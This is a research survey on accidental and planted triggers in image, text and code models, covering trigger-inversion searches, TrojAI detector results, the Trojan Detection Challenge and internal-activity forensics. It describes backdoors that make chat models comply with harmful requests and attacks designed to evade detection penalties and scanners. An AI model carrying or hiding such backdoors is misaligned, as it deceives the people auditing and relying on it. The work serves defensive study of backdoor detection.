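Tao and colleagues tested whether their list of attacks was complete by trying a kind of trigger that was not on it. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad areas of colour and fast ones for fine detail. They applied a mask and pattern to the waves and converted them back into a picture. Allowing only a small change, they found triggers that moved 89.4% of inputs to one class on average across the 20 models. The result looks like raindrops or ripples on water. An auditor could therefore check for every known attack on a list and still miss a strong trigger.

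### What the count of 315 means

In total, Tao and colleagues found 315 triggers in 54 clean models, 40 for images and 14 for text. Every model had at least one. They also ran three existing scanners on the downloaded models:

| Search | Triggers found | Kinds covered |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 24 | Patches |
| ABS | 53 | Patches |
| Pixel | 65 | Patches |
| Tao and colleagues | 315 | All four classes |

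ABS raises the activity of individual neurons to find those that push the model towards one label, then searches for a patch that activates them. Pixel searches directly for a patch that alters few pixels, replacing the pixel count with a smooth approximation that an optimiser can minimise.

Much of the gap between 65 and 315 reflects the range of triggers each tool can look for, so it doesn't show that the new search is five times better at finding patches. All three scanners look for patches, but Pixel found almost three times as many as Neural Cleanse, so a clean result from a single scanner gives an auditor little reassurance.

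The total of 315 also depends on how many targets the researchers tried. Pixel's 65 triggers outnumber the models, so some models must contribute more than one. Besides the five or six universal targets, Tao and colleagues tried only three to five pairs of victim and target class per model. An ImageNet classifier with a thousand categories has 999,000 such pairs, so a complete search would probably find many more triggers.

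Even a search limited to one target class can miss triggers. When Wang and colleagues planted nine trigger patches that all targeted the same traffic-sign class, one run of Neural Cleanse identified only one of them.

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face classifier with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in all. Searching every pair of victim and target classes would take about 278 days on the same hardware if each pair took as long as one class did.

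In the US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues describe, one team cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the classes whose triggers were shrinking fastest. Scanning takes longer for models that locate several objects in one scene, because the search also has to consider where each object is. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, took about 50 hours on average to check one such model.

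The finding that every model had at least one trigger depends on what counts as a trigger, but not on the total. Covering half of a picture with half of another worked almost every time on every CIFAR-10 model, so that kind of trigger alone would make the finding true for those models. Fixed patches are better evidence, and they succeeded at least 75.9% of the time on all 20 CIFAR-10 models.

### Which triggers an outsider could use

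The half-picture trigger shows a weakness in the size limit that Tao and colleagues use. The planted trigger covers half of the picture, so the limit allows the accidental one to cover half too. A person looking at half a car and half an aeroplane might reasonably give either answer, or both. A model that labels the picture "aeroplane" is therefore not clearly wrong, and the trigger arguably fails the condition that a human's verdict must stay the same.

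A small patch passes much more easily. The ImageNet patch described earlier is about 22 pixels square in an image 224 pixels wide, and it covers a fifth of the area of the planted patch that Tao and colleagues compare it with. It is visible, but it wouldn't make anyone mistake the object in the picture for something else. Faint patterns, stripes and mild colour filters probably pass too.

How pictures reach the model determines which of these triggers an outsider can use. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel and could in principle use any of them. A fixed patch is the easiest because they can paste the same one onto each picture, whereas they have to recompute a trigger that varies. Resizing or compression after the upload may weaken some triggers. For example, JPEG compression discards some of the fine detail that the wave-based trigger mostly relies on.

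An outsider who can only put objects in front of a camera has fewer options. Reese and colleagues point out that a patch can go on a physical object, but a filter or faint pattern would require changing the whole scene. They tested patches under more realistic conditions on traffic-sign classifiers, some clean and some with planted triggers. The test pictures were made the same way as the training pictures, with each sign placed on a background and effects such as rain and fog added. The researchers optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture.

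Large patches in the corner worked well, probably because they were big enough for the model to treat them as the main sign. Small corner patches, 16 pixels across in a picture 256 pixels wide, typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign, the closest match to the planted triggers in the same programme, did better. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, Reese and colleagues found none of this size that succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always had success rates close to 100%. Success rates were similar for clean and tampered models, which suggests that the remaining weakness comes from ordinary training.

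They also tested whether any patch would work, since a sticker might succeed just by hiding part of the sign. Patches of plain black or random noise had no effect in the corner of the picture. On the sign itself, small patches of noise or of an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Small black patches sometimes did better, but the optimised patches were always the most effective. An outsider would therefore need a specific pattern.

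These results are weaker than the 88.3% average for patches on CIFAR-10, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Many of the traffic-sign models had some training against adversarial inputs, and the patches had to work through simulated weather. Reese and colleagues also picked the class of sign to attack at random, whereas Tao and colleagues reported the best of several targets. Both experiments used only digital images, so neither measures how well a printed patch would work in front of a real camera.

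## Searching text and code models for triggers

An optimiser can find a patch that fools an image model by adjusting the patch's colours in small steps. Words can't be adjusted this way, because there is no word a tenth of the way from "tomatoes" to "potatoes". Auditors can still use trigger inversion on text models, but they need another way to improve a candidate trigger.

### Why text is harder

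The number of candidate triggers grows very quickly with length. A language model's vocabulary can contain up to about 150,000 tokens (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CSO-LLM*). An auditor can try every token on its own, but a vocabulary that size allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token sequences. At a million sequences per second, trying each one once would take over a century, and each needs testing on many inputs.

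Generative models also make the search harder because they can write any text, and every text is a possible target. With an image model, Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each class in turn. Researchers studying language models usually limit the outputs they check. Some treat the model as a classifier and compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Others pick a few target words and check whether the model writes them.

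A search for the words that push a model most strongly towards a label will first find words that are real evidence for that label, such as "magnificent" for "positive". The auditor has to filter these out to find accidental triggers such as "tomatoes".

### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

One family of methods gets around the lack of small steps by using the model's own numbers. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change gradually even though tokens can't, so an auditor with white-box access can compute the gradient $g$, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each number. If the trigger currently contains token $a$, the estimated effect of replacing it with token $b$ is

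$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with $e_a=(1,0)$, $e_b=(0,2)$ and $g=(0.5,-0.3)$. The estimate is $-0.5-0.6=-1.1$, so $b$ looks like a good replacement. A third token at $(2,1)$ would get an estimate of $+0.2$ and look slightly worse than the current one.

One gradient calculation estimates the effect of swapping in each token in the vocabulary. But the estimates are only accurate for small changes, and swapping a token is a big one. The auditor therefore shortlists promising swaps, runs the model on each, keeps the best and repeats. EliBadCode, the tool Chen and colleagues used to find triggers in code models, works this way.

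Other gradient methods put off choosing a token. Reese and colleagues describe two from their programme, PICCOLO and DBS, that insert a weighted mixture of all the tokens and adjust the weights gradually. The danger is that the search ends with a bit of everything, which nobody can type. DBS deals with this by computing the weights from adjustable scores $s_i$ and a temperature $T$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

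If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token 99%, which is close to selecting that token alone. Starting at a low temperature tends to leave the optimiser stuck on a poor token, so DBS changes the temperature during the search and gradually narrows the choice of tokens.

### Ranking single tokens and extending the best

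The other family does without gradients. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, test single tokens first and build longer triggers from the best ones. For each target label $t$, their method works as follows:

1. Remove tokens that plainly imply one of the labels.
2. Add each remaining token to a set of clean inputs and give it a score.
3. Keep the 20 tokens with the best scores.
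4. Extend each of the 20 with every allowed token, try the different orders, and keep the best 20 sequences.
5. Repeat step 4 until the sequences are three tokens long.

The main part of the score measures how far the model is from choosing the target. For a candidate trigger $z$, it is

$$M_t(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big]$$

where $x$ is an input with the correct label $s$, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives a label. The average covers inputs from every class except the target. $M_t$ is near 1 if the trigger does nothing and near −1 if it makes the model confidently wrong on every input.

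The method excludes words that legitimately suggest a label in two ways. First, Li and colleagues used the original model, before any fine-tuning, to measure how strongly each token by itself suggests a label. Their cut-offs removed 3,088 tokens as too positive and 3,028 as too negative. Second, they penalized the score of any candidate that produces internal activity similar to that of real inputs from the target class. Even if "magnificent" passes the first filter, it should score poorly because the model represents it much like a positive review.

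Researchers tested the method on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a Google language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In five copies they had planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made the model call negative reviews positive. The method ranked "seriously" among the top five single tokens for all five of these copies, and ranked the complete phrase first among three-token sequences for one copy and second for another. Its detection scores also separated the tampered copies from the clean ones.

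CSO-LLM, which the same group released in June 2026, keeps the step-by-step search but changes the penalty. It compares two directions in the model's internal activity $\phi$, one being the shift that the trigger causes and the other the path from a real input of another class to a real input of the target class:

$$C_t(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x'$ is an input from the target class. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and negative when they are opposed. The full score, for which lower is better, is $M_t+\lambda C_t$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

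In one tampered film-review model, "Effective" ranked first of about 30,000 tokens on $M_t$ alone, and "seriously" ranked 830th. With $\lambda=50$, "Effective" scored $0.241+50\times0.327=16.6$ and "seriously" scored $0.798+50\times0.100=5.8$, which moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

The group then planted triggers in four models with up to 4 billion weights, using film reviews and questions sorted into seven topics. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", they counted how many of the 30 trigger tokens across ten tampered models appeared in the recovered triggers. The table gives results for a film-review model with 600 million weights. For the first column of results, they added the phrase to positive reviews, and for the second, to negative reviews that they mislabelled as positive.

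| Method | Recovered, correct labels | Recovered, false labels | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 1,400 |
| UAT (gradient-guided swaps) | 7 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 |
| PICCOLO (mixtures) | 4 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 60 |
| DBS (mixtures) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 8 |
| GBDA (mixtures) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20 |

Across all the models and tasks, CSO-LLM recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens. For another planted trigger, the single token "mb", it recovered at least 8 of 10.

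This is impressive, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the gradient methods because it doesn't count different triggers that work just as well. Someone looking for accidental triggers would be happy with any that works. A method can also detect tampering without recovering the trigger. On the same 600-million-weight model, PICCOLO flagged 80 to 100% of the tampered copies and none of the clean ones, but recovered almost none of the phrase.

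CSO-LLM's main drawback is time. Even without tokens that would look odd in English text, the search has about 58,000 to consider. Searching for triggers of up to three tokens involves about 5.9 million candidates per target, far fewer than the 195 trillion possible sequences, but it still took almost a day per model. A faster version searches embeddings instead of tokens and takes 20 minutes, but it can't identify the trigger. The token search also depends on at least one of the trigger's tokens ranking in the top 20 by itself, so it could miss a trigger that works only as a combination, as the code triggers in an earlier section partly seem to.

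### Why these searches may pass over accidental triggers

Both of Li and colleagues' papers tested only planted triggers. Their methods may do worse on accidental triggers, because the exclusion that makes them good at finding "Tell me seriously" could also rule out words like "tomatoes".

Some kind of exclusion is clearly necessary, because the CSO-LLM search flagged 80% to 100% of clean models as tampered when it ran without its penalty. In one clean film-review model, the best three-token triggers were sequences such as "mess avoid waste", which are no more suspicious than "compelling refreshing refreshing".

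However, the penalty depends on how the model represents a word, so it can't check the human condition, which concerns what the word means to people. If a classifier has learned to treat "tomatoes" as a sign of a bad review, adding the word probably shifts the model's internal activity towards that of negative reviews, just as adding "awful" does, and the penalty can't be used to distinguish the two words. A planted trigger like "seriously" avoids the penalty because the model has learned it as a special case.

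An attack designed to defeat the penalty provides some evidence for this. When Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for "positive", CSO-LLM detected it in none of the ten models. But it detected "magnificent" in all ten when that was the whole trigger, so a trigger that lies in the target's direction can still be detected.

The choice of $\lambda$ is another concern. Tuning uses twenty copies of the model under audit, ten with a known trigger planted in them and ten without. The chosen value is the one that catches the most planted triggers while flagging fewer than 10% of the copies without one. Those copies probably still have any accidental triggers of the original, so a setting that reveals those triggers would be counted as producing false alarms and rejected.

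The list from the 2025 method may suit accidental triggers better because it relies on the model before fine-tuning. If a word is neutral to the original model but decisive for the fine-tuned one, it stays in the search. The list wouldn't help with a trigger already in the original model.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI, the US programme on planted backdoors, ran much larger tests of trigger inversion. In each round, a test team trained clean and tampered models, and competing teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

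According to Reese and colleagues, inversion achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. In 2021, the best inversion detectors scored 0.94 and 0.95 in two rounds on sentiment classifiers, and 0.92 in rounds on finding names in text and on answering questions. PICCOLO scored around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 text models, roughly half of which had been tampered with.

For generative models, BAIT, from the Purdue-led team behind PICCOLO and DBS, searches for the target output rather than the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model keeps producing the same continuation. It averaged an AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for adapted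 versions of older methods, and scored 1.00 in the programme's round on large language models.

BAIT only works if there is a memorised sentence to find. If an irrelevant word makes a model more likely to approve a request, the model may phrase its approval differently each time, leaving BAIT no fixed sentence to find.

Weaker triggers are also harder to detect, at least in language models. The models in that round had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and ran them on 12 models whose triggers fell short of that threshold. The results varied a lot, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. In a question-answering round, by contrast, weaker triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. Many accidental triggers work far less than 95% of the time, so the scores from the main rounds probably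 overstate how well the same tools would find them.

Reese and colleagues list several limits of inversion. It assumes a small, consistent trigger, takes a lot of computing, and can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same target or when a trigger looks like a normal pattern in the data. Accidental triggers often look like normal patterns. Reese and colleagues also found very few studies of accidental triggers in large language models, and their own chapter on the subject mostly examines models with planted triggers. Despite the perfect scores, they say that today's massive models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

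### Accidental triggers in text classifiers and code models

Two groups have used inversion to look for accidental triggers in clean text and code models. The triggers that Tao and colleagues found in 14 text classifiers are at most ten words long and succeed more than 80% of the time. Ten words is a lot to add to a text that may be only a sentence long, so this success rate is most worrying for short triggers unrelated to the label, like "tomatoes".

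Chen and colleagues covered more tasks. They searched for triggers in 44 scenarios, each a combination of a model, a task and a target. For 36 of these, they fine-tuned three small code models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) on four tasks, with twelve targets across the tasks. For the other eight, they used two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, without fine-tuning and only for summaries, with four targets each.

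Because the triggers are new names for variables or functions, they don't change what the program does, and the human condition is easier to meet than with film reviews. EliBadCode keeps only tokens that can form valid names, then swaps them to reduce a loss that depends on the task:

- For detecting defective code, the loss is the usual classification loss for the opposite label.
- For code search, it is $(1-f(q,c\oplus z))^2$, where $f$ is the match between a query $q$ and code $c$ with the trigger $z$ added. The loss is zero when the match is perfect.
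- For summaries and repairs, it is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log p(k\mid y_{<j},\,c\oplus z)$. This gets smaller as the target word $k$ becomes more likely at each of the $N$ positions in the output, given the text $y_{<j}$ written so far.

In the last two tasks, each target is the opposite of what the model would normally write. For example, the trigger should change "open" to "close" in a summary, or "==" (equal) to "!=" (not equal) in a code repair.

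| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, label 0 to 1 | 18.1% | 2.8% | 62.3% |
| Defect detection, label 1 to 0 | 57.2% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Summaries, average of four targets | 5.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Repairs, average of four targets | 5.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Code search, average position in results | 27.2% | 28.1% | 26.5% |

The first four rows are attack success rates. In this dataset, label 1 normally means defective, so the second row measures attacks that would hide a bug. For code search, a lower percentage means a stronger attack. The snippets probably started about halfway down the list, because their rank returned to between 47% and 50% after the researchers trained the models to ignore the triggers. Attack success rates on summaries averaged 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder.

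UniXcoder's defect detector was right only 65.6% of the time without any trigger, and the other two were right about 61% of the time. Always giving the more common label would be right at least 50% of the time, so these detectors barely meet the condition that a model be accurate on ordinary inputs. Predictions this uncertain may also change when someone substitutes a random name. Success rates for random names would show how much of the 62% and 74% is due to the triggers.

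The gap between UniXcoder and CodeT5 is also surprising, since both learned the task from the same data. The data may explain which triggers a model picks up, but something else must also affect how strong they are. Another possible explanation for the gap is that EliBadCode is worse at finding triggers in CodeT5 than in UniXcoder.

Some triggers would look strange to a programmer. In one piece of defective code, changing a name to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT label the code as sound. Others could pass for normal names. Changing "id" to "jupyter_eid" in a function that closes an item made StarCoder describe the function as opening a project in an editor.

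The most realistic case involves a single common word. For the query "Read credentials from file", CodeBERT's search results included a function with a secret key written directly into the code, a well-known security mistake. Renaming one of the function's inputs from "path" to "filename" moved the function from sixth place to second. A programmer could easily make that change innocently, since "filename" appears in 3.66% of the examples in the dataset. The word is also fairly reasonable to associate with a query about files, so this case is less clear than "tomatoes". But the new name doesn't make the function a better answer, and the higher rank makes a programmer more likely to copy it.

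### Looking for more than one trigger

EliBadCode tends to find one good trigger and return slight variations of it. This is fine for confirming that a model has been tampered with, but a clean model may have many unrelated accidental triggers, so Chen and colleagues developed ScanNBT, which searches in rounds. After ten updates in a row without improvement, it saves the best trigger so far, bans that trigger's tokens, and starts again from random tokens.

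Variety here is the number of different tokens in all the triggers found, divided by the total number of tokens. For triggers that hide defects from CodeBERT, it rose from 0.21 with EliBadCode to 0.93 with ScanNBT. ScanNBT's ban on reusing tokens from one round in the next makes a high score almost inevitable. The triggers also stayed about as strong, which is more informative. Their average success rate was 22.0% on defect detection and 7.4% on summaries, compared with 20.9% and 6.8% for EliBadCode. CodeBERT therefore seems to have many separate weaknesses, and removing one would leave the others.

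The running time was about the same, at roughly 15 minutes per target for defect detection and five hours or more for repairs. But banning tokens means ScanNBT can miss triggers. Once it has used "filename" in one trigger, it can't find any other that contains that token.

A single search can also miss stronger triggers. EliBadCode's trigger for changing "close" to "open" in CodeBERT's summaries succeeded 1.3% of the time in the main experiment, but its triggers for the same change averaged 11.9% in the later comparison with ScanNBT. A low success rate may just mean that the search went badly. Both tools also search only for triggers that are names. Chen and colleagues suspect that indentation, loops and other aspects of a program's structure could act as triggers, but current gradient methods can't search for them.

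### Small classifiers and generative models

Accidental triggers were much stronger in most of the small classifiers than in the generative models. CodeT5's defect detector is the exception, with rates of 3% and 10%. No trigger for summaries or repairs in the main experiment had a rate above 22%, and most were below 10%.

The low attack success rates for generative models are partly a result of a stricter test, so they don't show that these models are safer. A classifier in these tests has only two possible answers, so a trigger that pushes it away from one pushes it towards the other. For a summary, the trigger has to make the model write one particular word. If the model instead writes "deletes" where it should have written "opens", the summary is just as misleading, but the attack counts as a failure.

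How people use a language model may matter more than whether it can generate text. If a product reads only the model's decision to approve or reject a request, the model is effectively a classifier, and the higher rates may be a better guide. CSO-LLM's tests used language models this way, but they measured how well it recovered planted triggers. Li and colleagues leave the search for triggers and "non-malicious biases" in freely written text to future work.

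All of these models are small or old by current standards. CodeBERT dates from 2020, CodeT5 from 2021 and UniXcoder from 2022. The versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder that Chen and colleagues searched have only 1 and 1.3 billion weights, and the largest model in the CSO-LLM tests has 4 billion. TrojAI did not cover models with more than 7 billion weights, reasoning models or agents. Chen and colleagues tried three triggers from a small imitation of GPT-3.5 on GPT-3.5 itself, and one worked 12% of the time. StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder were about as vulnerable on summaries as the smaller models, which is some evidence against the idea that a larger model relies less on single words because it makes better use of the rest of the text.

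## How accidental triggers differ from planted ones and from adversarial inputs

An auditor who finds a working trigger by searching a model still doesn't know whether somebody planted it. Researchers have looked for telltale signs, but most are unreliable. Even if nobody planted the trigger, it may have no basis in the training data, which would make it closer to an adversarial input than to something the model learned by accident.

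### Why the data alone cannot settle it

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They give two examples from ImageNet.

In the first, an attacker pastes computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in the training set. The labels stay correct because the pictures still show cats. A model trained on them leans towards "cat" whenever a picture contains a hat, so the attacker can later add a hat to a picture of something else to push the model towards that answer. But someone who happened to collect a lot of photographs of cats in hats could end up with much the same data, and much the same model, without any attack.

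In the second example, nobody alters the data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball". Similarly, adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer". These are less convincing examples of accidental triggers than "tomatoes", because the first picture does contain a tennis ball, and antlers are good evidence of a deer.

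The hats are enough to make the point, though. A detector that sees only the data has to treat the attacker's hats and the collector's hats alike. This doesn't make detection hopeless, but it does mean that every detector relies on an assumption and can fail when the assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four that existing defences make:

- Poisoned examples (the ones an attacker has altered) look different from clean ones inside the network. An attacker who knows about the defence can design a trigger that avoids this.
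- The trigger has a certain size or shape. Neural Cleanse assumes that it is small, and a hat doesn't have to be.
- Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean inputs. They may well help if the attacker leaves the labels correct.
- The clean data has enough common features for a model to do well while ignoring rare ones. In real datasets, many useful features occur in only a few examples.

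### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They treat a feature $\phi$ as a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a picture contains a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin on examples with the feature that it did not train on, when its training set contained exactly $k$ others. The margin is the model's lead for the label attached to the example, which for a poisoned example is usually the attacker's target. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more training example:

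$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If the average margin is 1.00 with 250 red squares in the training set and 1.02 with 251, the strength at that point is 0.02.

In one experiment, researchers added a red square to 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, gave all of those images the same label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Each half usually contained about 230 to 270 of the 500 altered images, so comparing the models shows the effect of a few extra examples. The margin on altered images rose steadily with the number of altered images in the training set, while the margin on clean images did not change.

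There are two arguments for expecting a planted trigger to be the strongest feature. First, the trigger has little effect before the attack and a large effect after it, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. Second, if an equally common feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

The second argument is a good reason to look for strong features, but it doesn't show whether a feature was planted. On a clean dataset, the same method would return the strongest natural feature, which might be an accidental trigger or something entirely legitimate. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding a few pictures of the breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on it.

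They tested the assumption on eight planted attacks by checking whether estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones. The AUC was at least 97% for seven attacks, but only 60.9% for the eighth. The eighth attack put the trigger on 5% of the images, or about 1,250 in each random half, and adding more images with the trigger made no difference to the model's output. Presumably the model had already learned the trigger as well as it could. When they trained on random 30% samples instead of halves, the AUC rose to 99.3%.

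The failure matters for accidental triggers because strength measures how fast a model is still learning a feature. A feature that completely controls the output can have a strength of zero if the training data contains plenty of examples of it. An auditor who relies on strength could therefore miss the date stamps that appeared in every review of one class in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier.

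The method works well against planted triggers. In the first of the eight attacks, removing the most suspicious 10% of images and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points. But the method requires the training data and a very large number of training runs, and few auditors of deployed models have the data or can do that many runs.

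### The Trojan Detection Challenge

An auditor with only the finished model could try to recover the exact text that an attacker planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a 2023 competition that tested whether this is possible. The organisers fine-tuned open language models to write 100 target texts, each in response to any of ten planted triggers. Entrants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. A real auditor would have a harder job because they would have no list of targets or sample triggers.

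The organisers scored entries on two measures. Both use BLEU, which rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1 by counting the short word sequences they have in common. The reverse-engineered attack success rate compares the model's output with the target when the model reads a submitted trigger. Recall compares the submitted triggers with the planted ones:

$$R = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}{n}$$

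Here $n$ is the number of triggers planted for one target, and $b_j$ is the BLEU score between planted trigger $j$ and the submission closest to it. The final figure is the average of $R$ over all targets. Recall therefore measures how closely the submissions match the planted triggers, not the share of triggers that an entrant recovered. If the closest matches to two planted triggers score 0.25 and 0.09, recall is 0.17 even though the entrant found neither.

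The winning team scored 0.987 for attack success and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the sample triggers would get a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 from chance overlaps, so Maloyan and colleagues describe the winning recall as no better than chance. Maloyan's later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts the baseline at about 0.14, which would make the winners slightly better than chance. Either way, their strings produced the targets almost perfectly and had almost nothing in common with the planted triggers.

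In the practice-round models, an optimiser that started from a planted trigger easily found strings that worked better as triggers. The organisers tried to correct this for the final round and only partly succeeded. One team found that a search for one target's trigger went much faster if it started from a planted trigger for another target, even when the two target texts were unrelated. This trace of the planting suggests that the planted triggers have something in common inside the model, but an auditor would need to know one of them to use it.

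These results show that a string's success is poor evidence that somebody planted it. They are weaker evidence about accidental triggers in clean models, because the organisers had trained these models to write the targets, which probably made the targets easier to force. Each string is also a whole prompt, whereas an accidental trigger has to change the model's decision on many different inputs.

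### Substitute words that also work

Even the attacker's own trigger may not be a single fixed text. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted triggers that make chat models answer harmful requests, then tried pieces of each trigger on 50 requests. For the trigger "BadMagic", the success rates were:

| Text added to the request | Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) |
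|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

One paper concludes that the trigger for a planted backdoor is not unique. All the substitute triggers in its experiment are fragments of the original, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated words would work. But an auditor who recovered only the fragment "gic" could easily mistake it for an accidental trigger.

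### What happens inside the model

Internal activity looks like a more promising place to find signs of tampering. Chen and colleagues recorded CodeBERT's activity on 1,000 pieces of code and mapped it in two dimensions for each of the model's twelve layers. In a tampered model, inputs with the planted trigger gradually moved away from clean inputs and formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, whereas inputs with an accidental trigger in a clean model stayed mixed with normal ones in every layer.

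They also measured how far each kind of trigger moved the model's internal activity:

| Kind of trigger | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.34 | 0.57 | 1.08 | 6.66 | 7.82 |
| Accidental | 0.97 | 1.43 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 2.82 |

The accidental trigger has the larger effect up to layer 7. At layer 8, the planted trigger's effect abruptly becomes larger, as if the model detects the trigger there and processes the input differently from that layer on.

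However, the planted triggers succeeded almost every time, while the accidental ones succeeded at most 57% of the time on this task. An input whose label doesn't flip is unlikely to move far from the normal inputs, so some of the mixing between triggered and normal inputs may just reflect a weaker trigger. A fairer test would compare only the inputs that each trigger flips, or use a planted trigger that works about half the time.

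Planted triggers don't always produce a separate cluster either. In the chat models that Li, Han and colleagues tampered with, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's middle layers treat it more like a harmless request. The difference is probably because this attack aims to make the model comply, and the model already has a normal way of complying with harmless requests. An auditor looking for an isolated cluster could miss this kind of trigger.

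In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied planted triggers in more detail, using models with 1 and 8 billion weights. A three-word phrase, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", makes these models continue an English text in French, and a similar phrase makes them switch to German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They then examined which features are active when the trigger is present and which change the output when switched on or off.

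Features that detected a trigger often gave little control over the model's output. At layer 15 of the larger model, features in all three places examined detected the French trigger perfectly. But only features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, gave much control over the language. In one run, switching off selected residual-stream features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. In another run, a feature in the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, detected the trigger perfectly, but switching off the selected features there had no effect.

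Earlier work on the same models found that the triggers take over components the models already use for ordinary French and German. A planted trigger therefore doesn't need components of its own, which removes another possible sign of tampering. Antoun and colleagues did not study accidental triggers, but these presumably work through existing components too.

A 2026 proof shows that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of deep feedforward networks, and that these backdoors are statistically undetectable even to someone who has all the weights.

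### Scanners that look for the poison

Some detectors avoid the problem by looking for traces of the attack rather than for triggers. Microsoft researchers took this approach in 2026 with a scanner called "The Trigger in the Haystack". According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), the scanner relies on the model having memorised some of the poisoned training examples. It lets the model generate text without a prompt so that pieces of those examples leak out. It then uses patterns in the model's outputs and attention to identify working triggers, and doesn't need to know the trigger or the target in advance.

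Accidental triggers don't come from poisoned training examples. The training reviews that led a classifier to count the word "tomatoes" against a review are ordinary, and they would not look suspicious even if a model repeated them word for word. A clean result from a scanner that looks for leaked poisoned examples is therefore no evidence that a model is free of accidental triggers. A leaked example that pairs a strange phrase with an unwanted response, however, would be good evidence that someone planted a trigger.

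Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether poisoned training data leaks into a model's output. They had trained a model to respond with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses an obsession with the series. They generated 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not set off the backdoor.

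This is a narrow test of one part of the scanner. The trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there is no fixed phrase to memorise. A scanner might do much better on a fixed phrase like "BadMagic". The single hit is also weak evidence, because a clean model might mention Harry Potter once in 512 texts too.

Their own method, activation matching, does not require memorised poison. It works as follows:

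1. Choose a public model that is probably clean.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how much their activity differs.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences to work out what the suspect is hiding.

For a prompt $x$, the difference is

$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert$$

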